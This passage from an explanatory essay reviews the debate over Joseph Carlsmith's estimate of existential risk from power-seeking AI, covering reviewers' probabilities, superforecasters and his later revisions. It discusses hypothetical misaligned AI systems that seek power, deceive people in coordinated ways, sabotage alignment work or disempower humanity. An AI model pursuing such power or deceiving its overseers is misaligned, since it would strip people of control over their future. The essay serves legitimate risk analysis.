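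Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought the argument for survival was conjunctive. He also saw no sign that Carlsmith had the skill to make his later probabilities as extreme as they needed to be.

### Do multiplied estimates come out lower?

If Carlsmith had put each premise near 50%, so that the number of premises determined his answer, going from six premises to three would have raised it about eightfold. Instead, it fell from 5.1% to 4.55%, which required giving the last of the three premises only 20%.

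This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith already knew his first answer and wrote that he had tried to make his probabilities "consistent across the board". He may even have adjusted too far. Whenever all six premises are true, the three premises in the shorter version are also true, so that version should give at least 5.1%. It gives slightly less, which could be rounding but suggests he was matching a figure he already had.

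Other people's estimates are a better test, and they tend to support Soares. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer of the report, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to about 44%, but put the overall risk at 65%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also reviewed the report. Their median answers for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%.

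The fivefold gap between the superforecasters' figures may come partly from the way medians work, because multiplying medians can give a different result from taking the median of each person's product, even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, three people might judge two premises. One says 90% and 20%, another says 20% and 90%, and the third says 20% to both. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. But the individual products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so their median is 18%.

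Kokotajlo's gap doesn't have that problem because it involves only one person, but some of it could be risk from catastrophes that bypass a premise. The forecaster Eli Lifland explicitly allowed for such catastrophes. His premises multiplied to 30%, and he put the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe of any kind at 35–40%.

Raising Carlsmith's 5.1% by the same proportion as Kokotajlo's gap would give about 8%. Multiplying it by five, as if the superforecasters' whole gap were bias, would give about 26%. Both are far below Soares's 69% for the same six premises. The bias is probably real, but it can't explain most of the difference between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates.

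### Winning, and the number of players

Lifland made his own version of the objection with an analogy to strategy board games. Good players think about win conditions, the positions from which they can feel confident of victory. For AI, the final win condition would be a world where aligned systems are in place and the chance of anyone building a dangerous misaligned one is close to zero. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to ask whether some particular system will disempower humanity, which Lifland thought made it hard to account properly for how many developers there might be.

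If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that takes over, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The risk is lower if their outcomes are correlated, as they will tend to be when developers use similar methods. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, the risk is only 5%.

Carlsmith agreed that the world needs to reach a state where nobody deploys such a system. He thought asking about the best outcomes was too broad for his report because it would bring in human misuse of aligned AI, mediocre futures and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that the report could leave out unrelated dangers, but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

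### Uncertainty about the inputs

Another essay, *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), argued in the opposite direction. It used Carlsmith's model but assumed that people are uncertain about each input by about an order of magnitude. It found that the risk was low in most possible worlds and very high in a few.

In the example of the fragile and sturdy worlds, suppose a separate coin toss now decides whether each of the three steps has a 90% or a 10% chance. There are eight equally likely combinations. In one of them the risk is 73%, and in the other seven it is about 8% or less. The average is still 12.5%, which is the chance of catastrophe for someone who doesn't know which combination is real. So the essay's lopsided result is no reason by itself to lower an overall estimate. The result does matter for policy, since finding out which world we are in might be very valuable.

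The result also depends on each step having its own coin. If one coin decides all three steps, the risk is 73% in half the worlds, and the average rises to 36.5%. In the comments, the author discussed whether the same people had been optimistic about several steps at once. Of the 42 people in the essay's survey, five gave exactly one probability below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four. The author accepted that the low answers clustered more than they would by chance, but not enough to overturn the conclusion. The author also rejected the choice between conjunctive and disjunctive models, and said a good model uses multiplication and addition where each is appropriate.

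### Survival stories

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have since built an estimate from the ways humanity might survive. Their paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI* describes four "survival stories": AI might stop improving for technical reasons, society might stop developing it, powerful systems might turn out to be aligned, or humans might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They estimate how likely each story is to fail, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply these probabilities to get the chance of doom.

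Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, praised the method in a commentary but thought it would tend to overestimate the risk, because people can survive in ways that nobody has listed. For instance, many superhuman systems with their own goals, none of them under human control, might stop one another from taking over. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" doesn't help, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Carlsmith's approach tends to underestimate the risk, because it leaves out unlisted routes to catastrophe. Dung therefore proposed using survival stories to set an upper bound on the risk and arguments for doom to set a lower one. If the lower bound is above the upper, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

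This is a sensible way to deal with missing scenarios, but it doesn't remove the bias that Soares described, because the survival-story method also multiplies probabilities. A forecaster who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance of failing will get about a 6% chance of doom, close to Carlsmith's figure. That 6% isn't necessarily an upper bound, since both bounds depend on someone judging the conditional probabilities well.

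### The 80% premise, four years later

The argument resumed on LessWrong in 2025. Yudkowsky cited Carlsmith's 5% estimate as an example of beliefs that sounded moderate at the time and looked absurd in retrospect. He said the estimate "involved only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

Another commenter replied that this was false. Carlsmith's 80% was the probability that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems once they became feasible. That is a stronger claim than that somebody would try to build them, and APS systems are a narrower category than agentic AI. The commenter put the premise at about 90%, or perhaps 95%, because some other design might prove more competitive. A third participant offered to bet that even 90% was too low, suggesting $1 billion a year of spending as the test, and said people were clearly trying to build such systems already.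 The commenter who had corrected Yudkowsky still agreed with him that the report suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy, partly because AI could take over without strong incentives to build APS systems.

Raising the premise's probability from 80% to 100% only increases Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%. If APS systems are also certain to be feasible by 2070, the remaining four premises multiply to about 10%. This corresponds to Silver's 25% after Trump had won four stages. Anyone who now accepts the first two premises and thinks the risk is far above 10% should conclude that Carlsmith's later probabilities were too low. He may have failed to properly imagine a world where the first two premises hold, or he may have been wrong about alignment and disempowerment to begin with.

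## The other reviewers and Carlsmith's revised estimate

Soares gave the highest estimate of the twelve reviewers whose comments Open Philanthropy published. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, putting the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Seven reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5%, and five gave estimates above it.

Open Philanthropy sent each reviewer the draft with a questionnaire. Reviewers had to summarise the argument, say whether they found it clear and convincing, comment on the idea of an APS system and put rough probabilities on the premises. The instructions appear at the top of Aschenbrenner's (2021) answers, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. A footnote explains the probabilities in terms of bets. For example, if you would rather win $10,000 on a ten-sided die coming up 1 than on Kanye West becoming the next president, you think West's chance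 is below 10%. Carlsmith added replies to the published copies. An economist who works on AI also sent a review but declined to make it public.

Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and at least one of them, Ben Garfinkel, had already read earlier drafts. The average of their answers therefore doesn't mean much, but where they disagreed is useful to see. The reviews date from 2021 unless the table gives another year.

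| Reviewer | Feasible by 2070 | Incentives | Alignment much harder | Over $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | none given | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
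| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein (added 2023) | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
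| Eli Lifland (added 2022) | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |

Soares's overall figure comes from the three-premise version. The computer scientist's answers are hard to interpret. The first may mean 0.99% rather than 99%, and the last may come from misreading the question.

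### Low totals for different reasons

Thorstad and the computer scientist gave numbers so small that they obscure the differences among the other ten reviewers. Those ten split over four premises, with answers from 10% to 90% on feasibility, 15% to 90% on alignment, 10% to 95% on damage and 20% to 95% on disempowerment. None of them gave less than 50% for incentives or for the final premise. Adding Thorstad back makes alignment and disempowerment by far the most divisive premises, because he gave alignment 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%.

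The sceptics disagreed about why the risk is low. The anonymous engineer was about as pessimistic as Kokotajlo on alignment and disempowerment, but expected warning shots and feedback to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, estimated 2% mainly because he doubted that anyone could build APS systems by 2070. If they can be built by then, his other numbers imply a 17% chance of disempowerment, about double Carlsmith's 8%, so people who no longer accept Wallace's timelines can't cite him as an optimist.

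### Could people correct a failure?

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner differed most over disempowerment, which Kokotajlo put at 95% and Aschenbrenner at 20%. Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of APS systems was 2030. He thought much of other people's optimism depended on warning shots, and he saw many ways the world might not get a suitable one. He was also pessimistic about how civilisation would respond. He argued that people should defer at least a little to the pessimists. If you see a one-in-five chance that someone who puts the risk at 90% is right, that possibility alone adds 18 percentage points to your own estimate.

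Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, thought that misaligned agents were nothing new and that competition kept them in check. His examples included Amazon and China, which he described as an agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He argued that a misaligned AI would emerge in a world full of other AI systems, including specialised ones for cyber defence, and that people could tell some of them to fight it. People could also attack its hardware. The US Navy could stop shipments of computing equipment, and Tomahawk missiles could destroy data centres. He thought catastrophe would require either a very sudden jump in one system's abilities or many systems deceiving people in a coordinated way for years.

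Carlsmith replied that no single system has to win for humans to lose power. Humans compete and no one person rules the world, but chimpanzees still have little power over their future. He imagined several powerful AI systems, each maximising clicks on a different website, that might hold one another in check while humans lost all their influence. Getting a misaligned system to fight on command, without grabbing power for itself, is also close to the problem of aligning it in practice. Since running a model takes much less computing power than training it, a rogue system might not need a large share of the world's computers.

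Carlsmith replied that rivalry between AI systems is not enough to protect people, who also need systems that they can control and that remain competitive with the rest. He thought that defensive tools and control over computing might help, but probably only temporarily unless people used the time to solve alignment.

Aschenbrenner also hoped that a frightening failure would lead to a moratorium. Carlsmith doubted that many systems would be dangerous enough to make the world ban a profitable industry but too weak to take over. Soares made much the same objection to Carlsmith's own hopes for warning shots.

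Aschenbrenner also disagreed about the last premise. He thought uncorrected systems would probably be only subtly misaligned, and that their values might even be better than human ones. But he still gave catastrophe a 50% probability at that step, which only halves his total, so most of his optimism came from the earlier premises.

Two of the reviewers nearer the middle thought Carlsmith had neglected less dramatic ways to fail. Nanda wanted him to say more about the biases of people deciding whether to deploy a system, and less about rational costs and benefits. Levinstein thought people might hand AI systems power voluntarily.

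### Would the systems seek power?

In his *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument. He thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, and he worried that talk of giving an AI "the right objectives" was misleading.

Garfinkel also questioned whether future systems would resemble individual minds. Building the International Space Station took thousands of people and many pieces of software. If AI takes over such work as a network of separate parts, the design of institutions may be a better guide than human evolution, and people may have more chances to stay involved. Carlsmith agreed that power-seeking would be less worrying if it arose only from how the parts interacted, but he added that if developers need machine learning to build the parts, much of the important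 thinking may happen inside them, where it is hard to inspect. One section of the report did make Garfinkel more worried, by giving him reasons to think people might use systems they knew were misaligned.

Wallace was hopeful for a different reason. He suspected that people would have to understand an AI's goals and motivations before they could build APS systems, so by then they would have the knowledge needed for alignment. He doubted that developers would teach goals through anything as crude as training data. Companies have since built very capable agents largely through training, without that kind of understanding, which counts against his view.

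Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that although power would help an agent achieve most goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

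He applies this to mathematical results that other researchers had offered as support for the argument, including a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximise its total utility. If the agent gets no utility from one region and can use that region's resources elsewhere, it will drain the region, regardless of who lives there. Thorstad objects that models like this start with an agent that lacks moral motivation, one wise enough to overpower humanity but unable to respond to the reasons against doing so. He adds that they provide little evidence about the choices that designers would make.

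Thorstad is right that the argument needs to show more than that power is useful. But the lack of a proof doesn't justify giving only a 0.1% chance that alignment will be difficult. An estimate that low requires strong positive reasons to think alignment will be manageable. Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that Thorstad now considers his total "too generous" and doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound.

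Carlsmith shows that someone with such a low estimate must think it very unlikely that they will later see evidence that raises it substantially. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so the chance of ever moving from p up to a higher number r can't exceed p/r. Someone at 0.00002% can assign at most a 0.01% chance to seeing evidence that raises their estimate to 0.2%.

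### The superforecasters

The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker, started a larger test in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to review the report. They answered nearly the same questionnaire, with an extra question about the multiple-stage fallacy. They worked alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their judgements. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023.

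The forecasters' final medians were 80% for feasibility, 90% for incentives, 58% for alignment difficulty, 25% for a trillion dollars of damage, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Their median overall estimate was 1%. The first three medians multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they were more worried than he was that people would be tempted to deploy misaligned systems. They were more optimistic about what would happen after dangerous systems existed, since the last three medians multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. Multiplying medians is imprecise, but even a fivefold error would leave a tenfold gap.

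On separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 40% seems oddly low next to the 80% they gave for APS systems. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wasn't sure they differed enough to explain the gap.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and their record was less proven on questions about the distant future. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He considered the last premise largely a question of ethics, where he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. But replacing their 40% with his 95% on that premise raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

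Carlsmith accepted that he couldn't ignore the superforecasters' low numbers altogether, since high numbers would have made him more confident in his view. He also noted that markets and academic economists did not seem to expect AI to cause explosive growth. Together, these made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

### Why Carlsmith went above 10%

Carlsmith raised his estimate before the superforecasters finished. In May 2022 he added a note to his report's abstract saying that the figure was now over 10%. He gave no new probabilities for the premises.

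Shorter timelines and stronger incentives can't fully explain the change, since even certainty about both would raise his original total only to 9.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise or about catastrophes that bypass the list. His replies in Soares's *Comments* suggest that he changed the disempowerment premise, which he was already thinking of revising. To reach 10% by changing that premise alone, he would have had to raise its probability from 40% to about 78%.

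He explained the revision in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had put the chance that APS systems would arrive at 65%, so his 5% total implied about a 92% chance that people would be fine if they did. But when he imagined facing a machine that was better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be very scared, and "more than 8% scared."

His example was GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose you give an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", a 50% chance of doom if it is, and 10% if it isn't. Your overall estimate should be 42%. But before the model exists, you might picture the scary version only vaguely and put doom at 20% in that case, for a total of 18%. Then the model arrives, as smart as you predicted, and you jump to 50%. Carlsmith compared this to soldiers who know before a war that some of their friends will die but don't take it in until they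 reach the trenches.

This supports part of Soares's complaint about method, because Carlsmith had made a mistake that he warned about in his own report. He thanked Kokotajlo for pointing out some of these dynamics to him years earlier.

But fear of a future machine is not evidence about how hard it will be to align. Carlsmith raised this problem himself, using the example of someone with a flying phobia. They know they will think a crash is more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate today. He decided to trust his future self about AI because he would have seen much more of it by then. By his own rule, he should have thought in 2021 that he was less than 50% likely to ever double his estimate. He wasn't sure that new evidence justified the increase, and acknowledged that he might have been wrong the first time.

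### His views since the revision

Carlsmith later came to think his report had left out part of an AI's decision about whether to seek power. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) observes that the classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily, by many different routes. Such a system would have little reason to worry about failure. A weaker one has to consider what it would lose if it failed and what it could get by cooperating. If it values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 40, it should attempt a takeover with a 90% chance of success but not one with a 30% chance.

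Carlsmith called his 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting these trade-offs, which critics had already raised. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, for example, had written that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he was unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take. Carlsmith's concession makes power-seeking less automatic, but he still found it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent system could take over easily. He did not give a new estimate for the argument.

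In November 2025 Carlsmith announced that he was joining the AI company Anthropic to help design the character and constitution of its model, Claude. In his post about the move, he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. The phrase covers anything from 10% to 99%. He set no deadline, so the figure isn't directly comparable with his earlier estimates for 2070.

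He didn't think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought the best available plan was to get lucky or to have less capable AI systems solve the problem in time. He had told Aschenbrenner that help from early systems was one of the main ways things could go well, but he was more pessimistic after spending much of a year working out a plan that relied on it. People would have to make rapid scientific progress with AI assistants whose work they couldn't fully check and that might be working against them.

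Carlsmith wanted governments and companies to stop anyone from building superintelligence until they understood far better how to do it safely. He did not think Anthropic should shut down on its own while others carried on. He took his job there because he thought it might be the best way for him to help, and said he would leave if he decided it was a mistake.
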